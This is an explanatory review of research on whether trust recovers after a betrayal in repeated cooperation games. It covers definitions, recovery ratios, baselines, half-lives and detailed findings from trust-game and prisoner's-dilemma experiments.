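# Whether trust recovers after a severe violation in repeated cooperation

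## What do trust, violation and recovery mean in repeated interaction?

Trust recovery, which psychologists more often call trust repair, is the return of one party's trust in another that has cheated or badly failed it. Psychologists and economists study it by running experiments in which people play simple games for money. Game theorists work out which strategies can restore cooperation after someone breaks it, and computer scientists design the rating systems that help strangers online decide whom to deal with. Some researchers now run the same games with AI agents. They all want to know how much trust returns, how long that takes, and whether anything prevents a full recovery.

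In *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008) had undergraduates play a repeated cooperation game on computers with a program they believed was another student. For one group, the program cooperated for ten rounds, cheated on rounds 11 and 12, and then cooperated on each of the next thirty rounds, whatever the participant did. For another group, it never cheated. The experimenters announced when ten rounds remained.

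After thirty rounds of good behaviour by the partner, cooperation had fully recovered but people's opinion of the partner had not, so whether trust recovered depends on which measure of trust is used. Over the last ten rounds, people whom the partner had cheated cooperated 92% of the time, compared with 88% for those whose partner had never cheated. On the very last round, when nobody could retaliate any more, the figures were 49% and 62%. That gap was not statistically significant in this experiment. When Lount and colleagues pooled two experiments and all their cheated groups, it reached z = 1.74, which is significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test. Asked afterwards how honest and trustworthy the partner was, the cheated group gave a rating of 5.07 on a seven-point scale, and the others gave 6.28. This gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

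### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Many researchers start from the definition that Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998) gave in *Not so different after all*. Trust is a psychological state, "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of what another person intends or will do. Both early experiments that followed trust round by round after a betrayal use this definition, one by Lount and colleagues and the other by Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) in *Promises and lies*. It requires both a positive expectation and a willingness to act on it, so someone who thinks well of a partner but will risk nothing does not trust in this sense, and neither does someone who takes the risk while expecting the worst. Cooperating or taking a risk can result from trust and can also produce it, but Rousseau and colleagues say explicitly that neither is trust.

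Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) had already made these distinctions for the workplace in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. In their model, an employee judges how trustworthy a colleague is from the colleague's ability and benevolence, among other things. That judgment and the employee's general readiness to trust people lead to trust, which is the willingness to be vulnerable. The risky act comes later and also depends on how dangerous the situation looks. In their example, an employee works smoothly with a colleague he does not trust at all, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any treachery. His cooperation is not evidence of trust, since he has little to fear. They also mention the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Lount and colleagues used, as a situation where conduct can look trusting but have other motives.

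That criticism applies to most of the thirty good rounds. While rounds remained, a participant could cooperate just to avoid provoking the partner to cheat back. Lount and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, which is why they treat cooperation on the final round as the clearest sign of trust.

Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, distinguishes "reliability trust", an estimate of how reliable something is, from "decision trust", the decision to depend on it. In his example, someone at a fire drill refuses to climb down from a third-floor window on an old, frayed rope, but uses the same rope in a real fire when there is no other way out. The person's estimate of the rope hasn't changed, but the decision has, because staying put has become worse. Both differ from the rope's trustworthiness, which is whether it will actually hold. Similarly, after a betrayal, people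 may go back to a partner because they have nowhere else to go, without thinking any better of him, or they may think better of him and still hold back because the stakes have risen.

Belief and behaviour sometimes match more closely. Schweitzer and colleagues had 262 participants decide each round whether to rely on a partner and then rate how much they trusted that partner. Only 24 ever rated their trust higher in a round when they did not rely on the partner than in a round when they did, though rating straight after choosing may have brought the two closer together. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of interpersonal Trust*, trace the two kinds of measure to two research traditions, one that treats trust as rational choice and one that treats it as a state of mind. Here, trust means the willingness to be vulnerable to a partner because one expects good behaviour. Costly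 choices and ratings are both evidence of it, and they can indicate different levels of trust for the same person.

Reputation, unlike trust, belongs to a community. Jøsang describes it as people's general judgment of a person's character, and points out that "I trust you despite your bad reputation" is a normal thing to say. The speaker has dealt with the person directly, and direct experience usually counts for more than hearsay. Trust and reputation can therefore recover at different speeds after a violation. A partner may trust the violator again after thirty good rounds, while a stranger who has only a stored rating to go on still sees the betrayal. Reputation damage is a record of past violations that affects how people judge later conduct.

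### The trust game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a trust game, the first mover may hand over money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second mover decides how much to give back. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the standard version in 1995. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an entry in an online handbook of experimental economics, each player began with $10 and the experimenters tripled whatever the first mover sent. Thirty of the 32 first movers sent something, $5.16 on average, although a first mover who expected a purely selfish second mover to keep everything would have sent nothing.

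Schweitzer and colleagues simplified the choices. The first mover receives $6 each round and can keep it all, keep half and leave the partner half, or pass it all, which triples it to $18.

| First mover's choice | Second mover's choice | First mover earns | Second mover earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $6 | none | $6 | $0 |
| Take $3 | none | $3 | $3 |
| Pass $6 | Return $18 | $18 | $0 |
| Pass $6 | Return $12 | $12 | $6 |
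| Pass $6 | Return $9 | $9 | $9 |
| Pass $6 | Return $6 | $6 | $12 |
| Pass $6 | Return $0 | $0 | $18 |

Passing represents trust because the first mover can lose the whole $6, and earns more than by taking it only if the partner gives back more than $6. In the repeated version, the same two people play many times, so each can learn what the other is like.

Passing money is an imperfect measure of trust. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that people also pass money out of kindness or because they have absorbed a norm, and that passing is a poor investment. In the 1995 experiment, first movers got back an average of about 50 cents less than they sent. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent also varies with whether the experimenter pays at random and whether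 the counterpart is simulated. Schweitzer and colleagues paid for one randomly drawn round and scripted the partner's moves. A passing rate of 60% in their laboratory may therefore not reflect the same amount of trust as 60% in another, so it is better to compare it with the rate in a comparison group from the same experiment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, with player A's points first in each pair.

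| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 points instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, but if both defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 points each per round, which is still less than 3.

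In repeated interaction, even a selfish player does better to cooperate if enough rounds remain. Defecting on a cooperative partner gains the player 2 points immediately, but if the partner then stops cooperating for good, the player earns 2 fewer points in every later round. This reason to cooperate disappears in a round that both players know is the last.

The two games also differ in what a wary player can observe. In the prisoner's dilemma, players see each other's moves after every round, so a player who has stopped trusting the partner still notices if the partner starts cooperating. In an ordinary trust game, a first mover who takes the money ends the round and doesn't learn what the partner would have done.

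### What makes a violation severe

A violation is an act or a failure that falls clearly below what the other party expected. It requires an expectation but no shared history. In one condition run by Lount and colleagues, the partner cheated from the first round. They count this as a breach because people bring some trust to a first meeting. The $5.16 that first movers sent to anonymous strangers supports this view.

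How bad a violation is can depend on the size of the loss, whether the partner meant it, whether the partner lied, and how often it happened. Experiments differ in which of these factors they vary, and some vary none. Lount and colleagues varied only the timing of the offence, which was always two defections in a row. Schweitzer and colleagues varied whether the partner lied. Every partner returned $0 in the first two rounds, but half had sent a note beforehand saying they would return $12.

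This second design is meant to separate the effect of deception from that of the loss itself. It does so only partly, because the false promises led participants to pass more often and so lose more money. Among participants whose partner sent no later promise or apology, those who had been deceived passed more often in round 2 and earned an average of $1.60 a round over the first two rounds, against $3.10 for those who received no false note. Deception is also confounded with intent. A player who simply returns nothing might be greedy or might be testing the other side, whereas Schweitzer and colleagues reason that a false promise beforehand marks the act as deliberate.

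Outside the games, researchers often sort violations into failures of integrity and failures of competence. *Dispositional Attributions and Deterioration of Trust Following Transgression*, a study of perceived intent and the severity of outcomes, notes that researchers have largely imposed this split themselves. *Why don't I trust you now?* concludes that managers may be forgiven for a single lapse but do severe damage if they repeat it. Its participants responded to written scenarios, so it records how they think they would feel.

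Most people would not call the betrayals in these laboratory studies severe, since they involved a few dollars and relationships that lasted minutes. Lount and colleagues say that ten rounds of cooperation cannot stand in for a year of working beside someone, and suggest that reactions outside the laboratory may be stronger than the ones they saw.

### Four courses that trust can take afterwards

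"Recovery" can mean partial or complete repair of trust. *How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022), a review of four decades of research, defines trust repair as any rise above the level just after the violation, and complete repair as a return to the level before it. Suppose 80% of people rely on a partner before a betrayal and 40% do straight after it. If the figure then rises to 50%, trust is partly repaired, though three quarters of the loss remains. A stricter standard is the level trust would have reached by now without the violation, which researchers can estimate from a comparison group whose partner never betrays them.

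If the partner behaves well from then on, trust might return to 80%, either within a few rounds or only after a great many. It might rise for a while and then settle at, say, 60%, even if the good behaviour continues. Or it might stay near 40% because low trust sustains itself, so the effect of the offence persists after the partner reforms, which is an example of hysteresis.

In an ordinary trust game, people who stop passing money also stop seeing how their partner would respond, so a reformed partner has no way to show the change. Two experiments left little room for this. Schweitzer and colleagues told participants each round what the partner had decided to return, even when they had passed nothing, and acknowledge that this favours recovery. In the experiment by Lount and colleagues, the partner was a program that kept cooperating however often the participant defected, when a human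 might well have given up.

Slow recovery and a ceiling are hard to tell apart for a different reason, which a little arithmetic makes plain. Let the percentage of people who rely on the partner after *n* good rounds be

T(n) = L − (L − 40) × e^(−kn)

where L is the level that trust is heading for and k is the speed of the approach. Take a slow but complete recovery with L = 80 and k = 0.05, and a faster recovery that stops at a ceiling, with L = 60 and k = 0.1. After four good rounds the first stands at 47.3% and the second at 46.6%. After ten they are at 55.7% and 52.6%. Only much later do they clearly part, and by round 50 they stand at 76.7% and 59.9%. Early on, each curve climbs at about (L − 40) × k points a round, which is 2 in both cases, so the data reveal the product of distance and speed and very little about either one alone. With thirty people in a group, a rate near 47% has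 a standard error of about nine points. A gap of less than one point is invisible.

Schweitzer and colleagues had about that many people in most of their groups, and four rounds of good behaviour before the announced final round. They fitted a curve of this general shape, on a transformed scale, and write that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". Every participant met a cheating partner, so they compared people who had also been lied to with people who had only been cheated. When neither group received a later promise or apology, the fitted gap in passing was 36 percentage points in the last of those four rounds. Their estimate for the indefinite future is 37 points, with a standard error of 17. The gap in that round is good evidence that deception slows recovery, but "never" depends on the shape of the curve they chose, because the experiment ended one round later.

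## How are the extent and speed of recovery measured?

Researchers can measure the extent of recovery with a recovery ratio, which is trust at a stated time after the violation divided by trust at a stated baseline. Studies use different baselines, and the same data can show partial recovery with one baseline and complete recovery with another.

### Recovery compared with what?

Suppose the members of a group can each invest up to 100 units a round with a partner. They send an average of 40 in round 1, when the partner is a stranger, and two more each round until they reach 58 in round 10. In that round, the partner keeps everything. They send 30 in round 11, but the partner never cheats again, and by round 30 they send 64. A second group, whose partner never cheats, also starts at an average of 40, but its growth slows after a time, and by round 30 its members send 80.

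| Baseline | Units sent | Recovery ratio at round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no history (round 1) | 40 | 160% |
| The pre-violation level (round 10) | 58 | 110% |
| The control group without a violation (round 30) | 80 | 80% |
| The trend of rounds 1 to 10, extended to round 30 | 98 | 65% |

Comparing current trust with the pre-violation level shows whether the partner has regained the trust they lost. Here they have, and trust now exceeds that level. Measuring how much the betrayal reduced trust requires the counterfactual baseline, the level trust would have reached by now without the betrayal. The last two rows are both estimates of that baseline. Extending the trend requires no second group, but it assumes that trust would have kept growing at its early pace. Here that assumption more than doubles the estimated shortfall, from 16 units to 34.

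If trust was still growing when the violation came, it can easily exceed its old level eventually. In Pant and Yu's simulations for *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), trust reached a median of 111% of its pre-violation level after 35 periods of cooperation, but this figure doesn't measure how much higher trust would have been without the violation.

A control group is usually the best guide to how people would have cooperated without the violation, and sometimes it is the only baseline. When the partner in the experiment by Lount and colleagues cheated in the first two rounds, participants had no earlier level to return to. They cooperated 69% of the time over the last ten rounds, against 88% in the control group, a ratio of 0.78. But with a control group, "full recovery" means finding no difference, and a small experiment may miss a real one. The 13-point gap in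 final-round cooperation after a late betrayal came from two groups totaling only 80 people. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval runs from a shortfall of roughly 35 percentage points to a surplus of about 9, which is compatible with both complete recovery and severe lasting damage.

To measure how much a violation reduces trust, a study needs a comparison group that did not experience it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) tracked the trust ratings of people whom a robot had let down. By the end, those who received an explanation gave a mean rating of 7.89, close to their rating before the failure, while those who received none gave a mean rating of 6.21. This difference is evidence that the explanation helped, but it cannot show how much the failure reduced trust, because the robot failed both groups.

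Someone deciding whether to stay with a partner or find a new one has reason to compare their trust in that partner with their trust in a stranger. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* argues that a violation can push trust below the level at which the relationship started. A partner who has regained half of the lost trust may then still be trusted less than a stranger. With an AI agent, experimenters can measure trust in a stranger by running the same agent without its memory of the partner.

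Some researchers measure from the low point instead. In *How Can I Trust You Again?*, Giacobbi and Lalot (2026) asked 263 people whose partner had been unfaithful to rate their trust in the partner from 1 to 5 before the betrayal, right after discovering it, and now. They measured recovery as the current rating minus the rating right after discovery. Someone whose trust went from 5 to 1 to 3 therefore scores the same gain of 2 as someone who went from 3 to 1 to 3, though only the second person has returned to their starting level. This suits the study's aim of finding which repair efforts go with a larger rise in trust, but it doesn't show whether trust fully returned.

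A percentage of the original trust level is also easy to confuse with a percentage of the trust lost. In the civilian sample of *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, average trust in a drone was 4.45 before it gave wrong advice, 2.73 afterwards and 3.29 after a repair phase. Trust after the repair phase was 74% of its original level, but participants had regained only a third of the trust they had lost. The 74% also depends on where the rating scale starts, since someone with no trust still scores 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Lount and colleagues' late-betrayal group rated the partner's trustworthiness at 81% of the control group's rating, which would be 77% if the same scale ran from 0 to 6. The share of lost trust regained stays the same when the scale shifts, so it is the safer measure for ratings, unless the loss was so small that dividing by it magnifies the noise.

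### How long recovery takes

Recovery time is the number of rounds of good behaviour needed for trust to reach a stated fraction of a stated baseline. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) uses a version of this measure in a simulation where an agent chooses among four partners each round. It counts the rounds from a change in a partner's behaviour until the agent again chooses that partner at 90% of the earlier rate.

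The half-life is the time it takes to close half of the remaining gap, which is ln 2 / k for an exponential recovery with speed k. The slow but complete recovery (k = 0.05) therefore has a half-life of about 14 rounds, and the one that stops at a ceiling of 60% (k = 0.1) has a half-life of about 7. The incomplete recovery is twice as fast by this measure because its gap is the distance to its own ceiling. If the pre-violation level was 80%, the slow recovery reaches 90% of that level in 33 rounds, while the incomplete one never reaches it. A half-life is therefore of little use without the level at which trust settles.

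Both measures can also be misleading when researchers apply them to a group average. If half the people return to 80% at once and the rest stay at 40%, the average is 60%, which looks like a partial recovery by everyone even though no one is at 60%. Preacher and Hancock (2015) show how to fit growth models in which the half-life can differ from person to person.

Trust may also reach a threshold and fall back. Lount and colleagues found that cooperation settled at a stable, high level after about five good rounds, yet in their pooled data those who had been cheated cooperated less on the final round. Five rounds is therefore the time to a first return, which may not have lasted. Shah and Pashea's measure also records a first return. In one set of runs, a cooperative partner became a hostile exploiter at round 81 and stayed one, yet the agent went back to it, with an average "recovery" time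 of 14 to 31 rounds depending on the agent's settings. A stricter measure would require trust to stay above the threshold for, say, ten rounds.

If a case has not recovered when a study ends, statisticians call its recovery time censored, because it is known only to be longer than the study. Leaving these cases out of the average makes recovery look faster than it is. In another set of Shah and Pashea's runs, the partner reformed at round 121 and the simulation ended at round 200. The reported time to re-engagement is an average over only the runs in which the agent went back, which were 16 to 20 of the 20 runs for each type of agent. The default agent's average was 10.3 rounds. If it had never gone back in four of its 20 runs, counting each of those as 80 rounds would raise the average to 24, and the true average would be at least that high.

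The distortion can also reverse a comparison. An agent that forgives half of its partners within five rounds and never forgives the rest looks faster than one that forgives all of them within twelve. Fairer measures are the share of cases that have recovered by each round and the median recovery time over all cases, which is defined as long as more than half recover.

Sample selection can cause a similar problem before anything is measured. Giacobbi and Lalot excluded 53 of 320 betrayed partners because those 53 had not tried to rebuild trust. That makes sense in a study of repair efforts, but the remaining sample probably overstates recovery among betrayed partners in general.

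### Separating the jumps from the slopes

In these experiments, trust tends to drop suddenly, jump part of the way back when the partner reforms, and then climb. *Modeling Discontinuous and Nonlinear Change* notes that many growth models assume smooth, linear change. A single straight line would spread the sudden drop over many rounds. Discontinuous growth modelling instead fits a line to each phase and estimates the jumps between them. Bliese, Adler and Flynn (2017), in *Transition Processes*, describe a basic model with three terms: the trend before an event, the jump at the event and the recovery afterwards. An experiment with both a violation and a repair needs five terms, because it has three phases, each with its own slope, and two jumps. Korsgaard, Kautz and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptualising time as a level of analysis*, argue that research on how trust changes over time has lagged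 behind the theory, and recommend an established longitudinal method that few researchers use.

In *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust*, Abramov, Miellet and colleagues (2020) applied the method to 234 Australian undergraduates to study how trust changes in people with traits of borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves persistently troubled relationships. Each student played 15 rounds of a trust game with a program they believed was another person. They could send it up to 100 units a round, which the game tripled. The program returned 34–44% of the tripled sum in rounds 1 to 4, enough for a modest profit, and at most 10% in rounds 5 to 7. From round 8 it returned 34–44% again. Students saw each return only after sending their money, so they could not react to it until the next round. The researchers therefore treated rounds 1–5 as the phase before the violation,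 6–8 as the violation phase and 9–15 as the recovery.

To predict the transfer in round 12, for example, the model takes the starting level and adds four rounds of the first slope, the drop, two rounds of the second slope, the upward jump and three rounds of the third slope:

46.42 + 4 × (−0.12) − 20.60 + 2 × (−0.80) + 10.83 + 3 × 1.26 = 38.35 units

In these "absolute" estimates, each jump compares a round with the one before it, and each slope is a change per round. "Relative" coding extends the line from an earlier phase and measures later jumps and slopes against it. The two codings give almost identical fitted transfers, but their coefficients refer to different comparisons. The relative figures below use the trend of rounds 1–5.

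| Term | Absolute estimate | Relative to the trend before the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, rounds 1–5 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Jump at round 6 | −20.60 | −20.49 |
| Slope, rounds 6–8 | −0.80 | −0.69 |
| Jump at round 9 | +10.83 | −10.91 |
| Slope, rounds 9–15 | +1.26 | +1.38 |

The two figures for round 9 differ because they use different baselines. After the partner reformed, students sent 10.83 units more than in the round before, but 10.91 units less than they would have sent if their early trend had continued.

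The shortfall of 10.91 units applies only to round 9. Transfers then rose 1.38 units a round faster than the projected line, so by round 15 the gap had shrunk to about 2.6 units (10.91 − 6 × 1.38). In the model, students send 42.1 units in round 15, which is 92% of the pre-violation level and 94% of the projected one. Averaging over the whole recovery phase gives 83%, because it includes the early rounds, when transfers were lower.

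This experiment cannot establish whether trust had fully recovered by the end. It had no group without a violation, so the counterfactual is an extended line whose slope has a standard error of 0.58. Over the ten rounds from round 5 to round 15, this alone adds an uncertainty of almost six units, more than twice the remaining gap. The model also cannot detect a ceiling, because its last line is straight. That line would pass the projected level about two rounds after the game ended, even if real trust were about to level off.

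The estimates also depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between phases. Fulmer (2010), in *Dynamic Trust Processes After Violation*, had already used the method on a 19-round trust game with 72 students and a partner who also cheated in rounds 5 to 7. Fulmer set the boundaries after looking at the data and counted rounds 5 to 9 as the phase of decline. That phase includes round 5, when students chose their transfer before seeing any cheating, and round 9, when they had already seen the partner behave well again. Fulmer also measured the drop as the difference between phase averages. Treating the fitted transfers from Abramov and colleagues this way shrinks the drop from 20.6 units to about 15 and steepens the decline within the phase from 0.8 to 2.4 units a round.

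Abramov and colleagues' findings on borderline traits show why the coding matters. Students with more of these traits sent less and less to a new partner while it was still cooperating. The first betrayal reduced their transfers about as much as other students', but they then sent more and more while the partner kept cheating. When the partner resumed cooperating, their transfers rose less than other students' did.

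The researchers also conclude that, with more traits, trust came back faster than it had formed. This is true in relative terms, but mostly because of the decline at the start. For each standard deviation of additional traits, the early slope was 1.12 units a round lower and the recovery slope was 0.43 units a round steeper, which made recovery 1.55 units a round steeper relative to the early slope. The 0.43 difference in recovery was not statistically significant. These findings are about traits in students and may not hold for patients. The average student reported fewer than two of ten traits, and only 16 reached the screening test's cut-off for a likely diagnosis.

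### What choices and questionnaires each miss

After the game, Abramov and colleagues asked the students how trustworthy the partner was. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the amounts sent during the recovery phase and 0.19 with the amounts sent before the violation. Schweitzer and colleagues found a much closer match when they asked for a rating straight after each choice, whereas a single rating at the end covers fifteen rounds of good and bad treatment. The students in Abramov's study also had no money at stake, since they received course credit whatever they did.

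Besides leaving the motive unclear, choices can hide differences in trust. When nearly everyone cooperates, as in the late rounds of the experiment by Lount and colleagues, the cooperation rate can't distinguish people who trust the partner fully from people who trust just enough to cooperate. Payoffs are an even poorer measure of trust. In Shah and Pashea's simulations of a partner that reforms, the agent's payoff returned to between 99% and 106% of its earlier level, depending on its settings. But the agent could invest with three other partners, and it earned 10 points in any round when it invested nothing, compared with a maximum of 12.5. Its payoff could therefore recover whether or not the agent trusted the reformed partner.

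Questionnaires can pick up doubts that never affect a choice, but people risk nothing by their answers, and questions about the past rely on memory. Giacobbi and Lalot's participants answered on average more than three years after the betrayal, so those who had made peace with their partner may have remembered the low point as lower or higher than it was. Results also depend on what is asked. In their second experiment, Lount and colleagues asked participants how likable, intelligent and moral the partner seemed, and combined the answers with scores for their written descriptions. After twenty good rounds, participants whom the partner had cheated late averaged 5.27 on this combined measure, and the control group averaged 5.37. The gap had been far wider in the first experiment, which asked at the end about honesty and trustworthiness. People may regain a good general opinion of a partner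 before they think him honest, though the two experiments also differed in their participants and in when they asked the questions.

### A checklist for claims of recovery

- What did the researchers measure: a costly choice, a rating, or only a result such as income? Did people have a reason other than trust to choose as they did?
- What is the baseline, and was trust still rising when the violation came?
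- Did the comparison group escape the violation, or did it only miss the apology or explanation?
- Is the percentage a share of the earlier level or a share of the loss?
- How many rounds of good behaviour came before the measurement, and did trust stay up afterwards?
- How many people never recovered, dropped out or never qualified for the study, and does the average include them?
- If the claim is that trust recovered fully, how large a shortfall could the study have missed? If the claim is that it never will, how long did anyone watch?

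## Does trust return in experiments with people?

In laboratory games, most people go back to cooperating with a partner who has cheated them, often after only a few rounds of good behaviour. Fewer go back, and they take longer, if the partner also lied or if the cheating came in the first rounds. People's opinion of the partner usually recovers less than their cooperation does.

### Cheating with and without lies

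In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, every participant saw the partner return nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and then $9, half of the tripled sum, in rounds 3 to 7. Half of the participants received a false promise before each of the first two rounds. Before round 3, the partner sent a promise, an apology, both or neither. This made eight groups in all, each of 30 to 39 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22. The promise before round 3 was to return $9 every round, "including the last one". The apology admitted fault and expressed regret, but offered no explanation or compensation.

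The passing rates below come from the average earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report. A pair earns $18 when the participant passes and $6 otherwise, so the passing rate is the pair's average earnings minus $6, divided by $12. The long-run rate is a forecast from their fitted curve. The last column averages participants' answers to four post-game questions about trust, integrity, honesty and reliability.

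| False promises in rounds 1–2? | Note before round 3 | Passed, rounds 1–2 | Passed, rounds 3–6 | Forecast long-run rate | Final rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 45% | 57% | 89% | 3.48 |
| No | Promise | 50% | 86% | 90% | 4.77 |
| No | Apology | 32% | 62% | 92% | 3.99 |
| No | Both | 58% | 79% | 86% | 4.85 |
| Yes | None | 71% | 36% | 52% | 2.21 |
| Yes | Promise | 65% | 47% | 60% | 2.65 |
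| Yes | Apology | 62% | 39% | 58% | 2.31 |
| Yes | Both | 69% | 50% | 73% | 2.64 |

The fitted differences between groups, in percentage points, show how trust changed from round to round. Participants chose before they learned the partner's decision, so when they chose in round 3 they had seen only the cheating, and by their choice in round 6 they had also seen three good returns.

| Comparison | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
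|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and cheating, compared with cheating only (no later note) | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| Promise compared with no note, after cheating only | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Promise compared with no note, after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| Apology compared with no note, after cheating only | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |
| Apology compared with no note, after lies | −1 | +2 | +5 | +5 |

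The lies made no measurable difference in round 3. Their effect appeared only once the partner began to behave well, when people who had received false promises responded much less to each good return. The lies may also have deepened the initial distrust without this showing in the data, because passing was already low in both groups. In round 3, people who had only been cheated passed at most 42% of the time, since those who also received a promise passed 58 percentage points more often.

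After cheating without lies, a promise led most people to trust again immediately. The group that received no promise had almost caught up by round 6, so the promise mainly sped up a recovery that good behaviour would have produced anyway. After lies, the same promise raised trust in round 3 by only 7 points.

Schweitzer and colleagues' evidence that an apology alone had no effect is weaker than it looks. The four groups that received no false promises were treated identically until round 3, yet their passing rates in the first two rounds ranged from 32% to 58%. The lowest rate was in the group that later received only an apology. In the model, this group was already significantly below the group without a note in round 2, before the partner had apologised to anyone. Both apology-only groups took part in a later period than the other six, so the comparison may partly reflect different people.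 From the first two rounds to the next four, passing rose by 29 percentage points in the apology group and by 12 in the group without a note. The apology may have helped, but with groups this small the difference could also be chance.

Their claim that trust never fully recovers from deception also covers people who received both a promise and an apology, but the evidence for this is limited. In those groups, the gap between people whom the partner had lied to and people it had only cheated shrank from 51 points in round 3 to 29 in round 4, 20 in round 5 and 16 in round 6. The forecast long-run gap is about 12 points, and the paper gives no significance test for it.

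It is also unclear whether trust fully recovered after cheating alone. No group had a partner who was honest throughout, so there is no baseline for the forecast of 89%. People whose partner returned $9 from the start might have passed every time. In the group that received no notes, participants also kept the money in more than half of the choices in the first two rounds, so they lost nothing and only learned that the partner would have returned none of it. After watching the partner return $9 five times in a row, this group still gave an average rating of 3.48, below the midpoint of the scale.

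Passing fell sharply in round 7, which the experimenters announced as the last. The promise explicitly covered this round, but a promise alone did not detectably reduce the fall.

The slow recovery of trust made lying unprofitable only after some time. Based on average earnings in the two groups without a later note, a partner who lied would have made $39.08 over the first six rounds, and one who only cheated would have made $37.40. If the forecasts are right, the liar would then earn about $3.33 less than the other partner in each further round.

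### Why a betrayal at the start does more damage

In that experiment, the partner cheated before participants had any reason to trust it more than a stranger. Theories differ on whether this timing makes a betrayal milder or worse. If trust builds gradually through good experiences, an early betrayal should do less harm than a later one because there is less trust to destroy. But people give extra weight to first impressions, which would make an early betrayal the hardest to undo.

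Lount and colleagues tested these predictions with 138 students in one experiment and 108 in another. The partner defected twice in a row, at one of three points in the game, and then cooperated for 30 rounds. The cooperation rates below are for the last ten of those rounds. The trustworthiness ratings are from the end of the first experiment, and the anger ratings are from the second, straight after the betrayal. Both ratings use seven-point scales.

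| Rounds in which the partner defected | Cooperation, experiment 1 | Trustworthiness, experiment 1 | Cooperation, experiment 2 | Anger, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 69% | 4.57 | 61% | 4.83 |
| 6 and 7 | 77% | 5.19 | 82% | 3.96 |
| 11 and 12 | 92% | 5.07 | 86% | 3.98 |
| None | 88% | 6.28 | 83% | 1.57 |

A betrayal in the first two rounds did the most damage in both experiments. The recovery ratio for cooperation, measured against the control group, was 0.78 in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. The ratios were 0.88 and 0.99 when the betrayal came after five good rounds, and 1.05 and 1.04 when it came after ten. The protection from five good rounds differed between the experiments. In the first, people betrayed at that point cooperated significantly less than people betrayed later, while in the second the two groups cooperated at similar levels.

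Trustworthiness ratings stayed more than a point below the control group's after every betrayal. Cooperation on the final round did not differ significantly in either experiment. In the first experiment, 53% of those betrayed at the start cooperated on that round, compared with 62% of the control group.

In the pooled data, people betrayed late cooperated slightly more than the control group in the eight rounds after the experimenters announced that ten remained (z = 1.70). Lount and colleagues suggest that people may take more care with a partner who has shown they can also compete. But they had not predicted this result, and it is significant only on a one-sided test, as is the pooled gap on the final round.

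The groups also saw slightly different amounts of cooperation, because a partner who defected later had cooperated beforehand as well. When the last ten rounds began, the partner had cooperated in 20 of 22 rounds (91%) with people betrayed at the start, and in 30 of 32 (94%) with those betrayed late. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain gaps of 23 and 25 points in people's own cooperation, so the order of events probably matters in its own right.

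The averages also don't show a split among people betrayed at the start. In the first experiment, their individual cooperation rates had a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is about 0.46, which would occur only if every person cooperated either always or never. In the second experiment, the standard deviation was even closer to its maximum, at 0.45 out of a possible 0.49. Most of these people must therefore have cooperated nearly all the time or hardly at all. An early betrayal seems to have left some people almost unaffected and stopped others from cooperating for at least thirty rounds.

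Those who stopped cooperating may have distrusted the partner, but they may also have learned to exploit it, because defecting earns the most against a partner who cooperates unconditionally. Someone who began defecting in self-defence after round 2 would soon have discovered this.

The second experiment offers some evidence for distrust. Lount and colleagues asked participants for their impression of the partner immediately after the betrayal and again after every ten rounds. The impression they reported right after the betrayal statistically accounted for the effect of timing on later cooperation, but anger did not, and differences in anger had mostly faded after twenty good rounds. This fits the idea that an early betrayal creates a lasting bad first impression. But it doesn't rule out exploitation, because people with the worst impression were probably also the quickest to defect, and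 therefore the most likely to learn that defecting was safe.

The possibility of exploitation may also help explain why these results differ from those of Schweitzer and colleagues, who saw a strong recovery after plain cheating in the first two rounds. In their trust game, a selfish participant who feels sure of receiving $9 earns more by passing than by keeping $6, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, one who feels sure of the partner's cooperation earns more by defecting. Growing confidence in the partner therefore increases passing in the trust game but can reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The rest of the disagreement may arise because Schweitzer and colleagues had no group with an honest partner, so they could not have detected a shortfall like the one that Lount and colleagues found.

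### Do later betrayals hurt more?

*When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) seems to contradict this, because people reacted more strongly to a later betrayal. In the experiment, 225 students played a prisoner's dilemma with a program that defected after either 5 or 15 rounds. The program kept defecting for several more rounds, then apologised and asked to return to cooperation. In some groups it also offered compensation. Participants could send messages throughout. Among those who did, 40% insulted the partner and 15% accused it of lying when the betrayal came after 15 rounds, compared with 25% and 3% when it came after 5.

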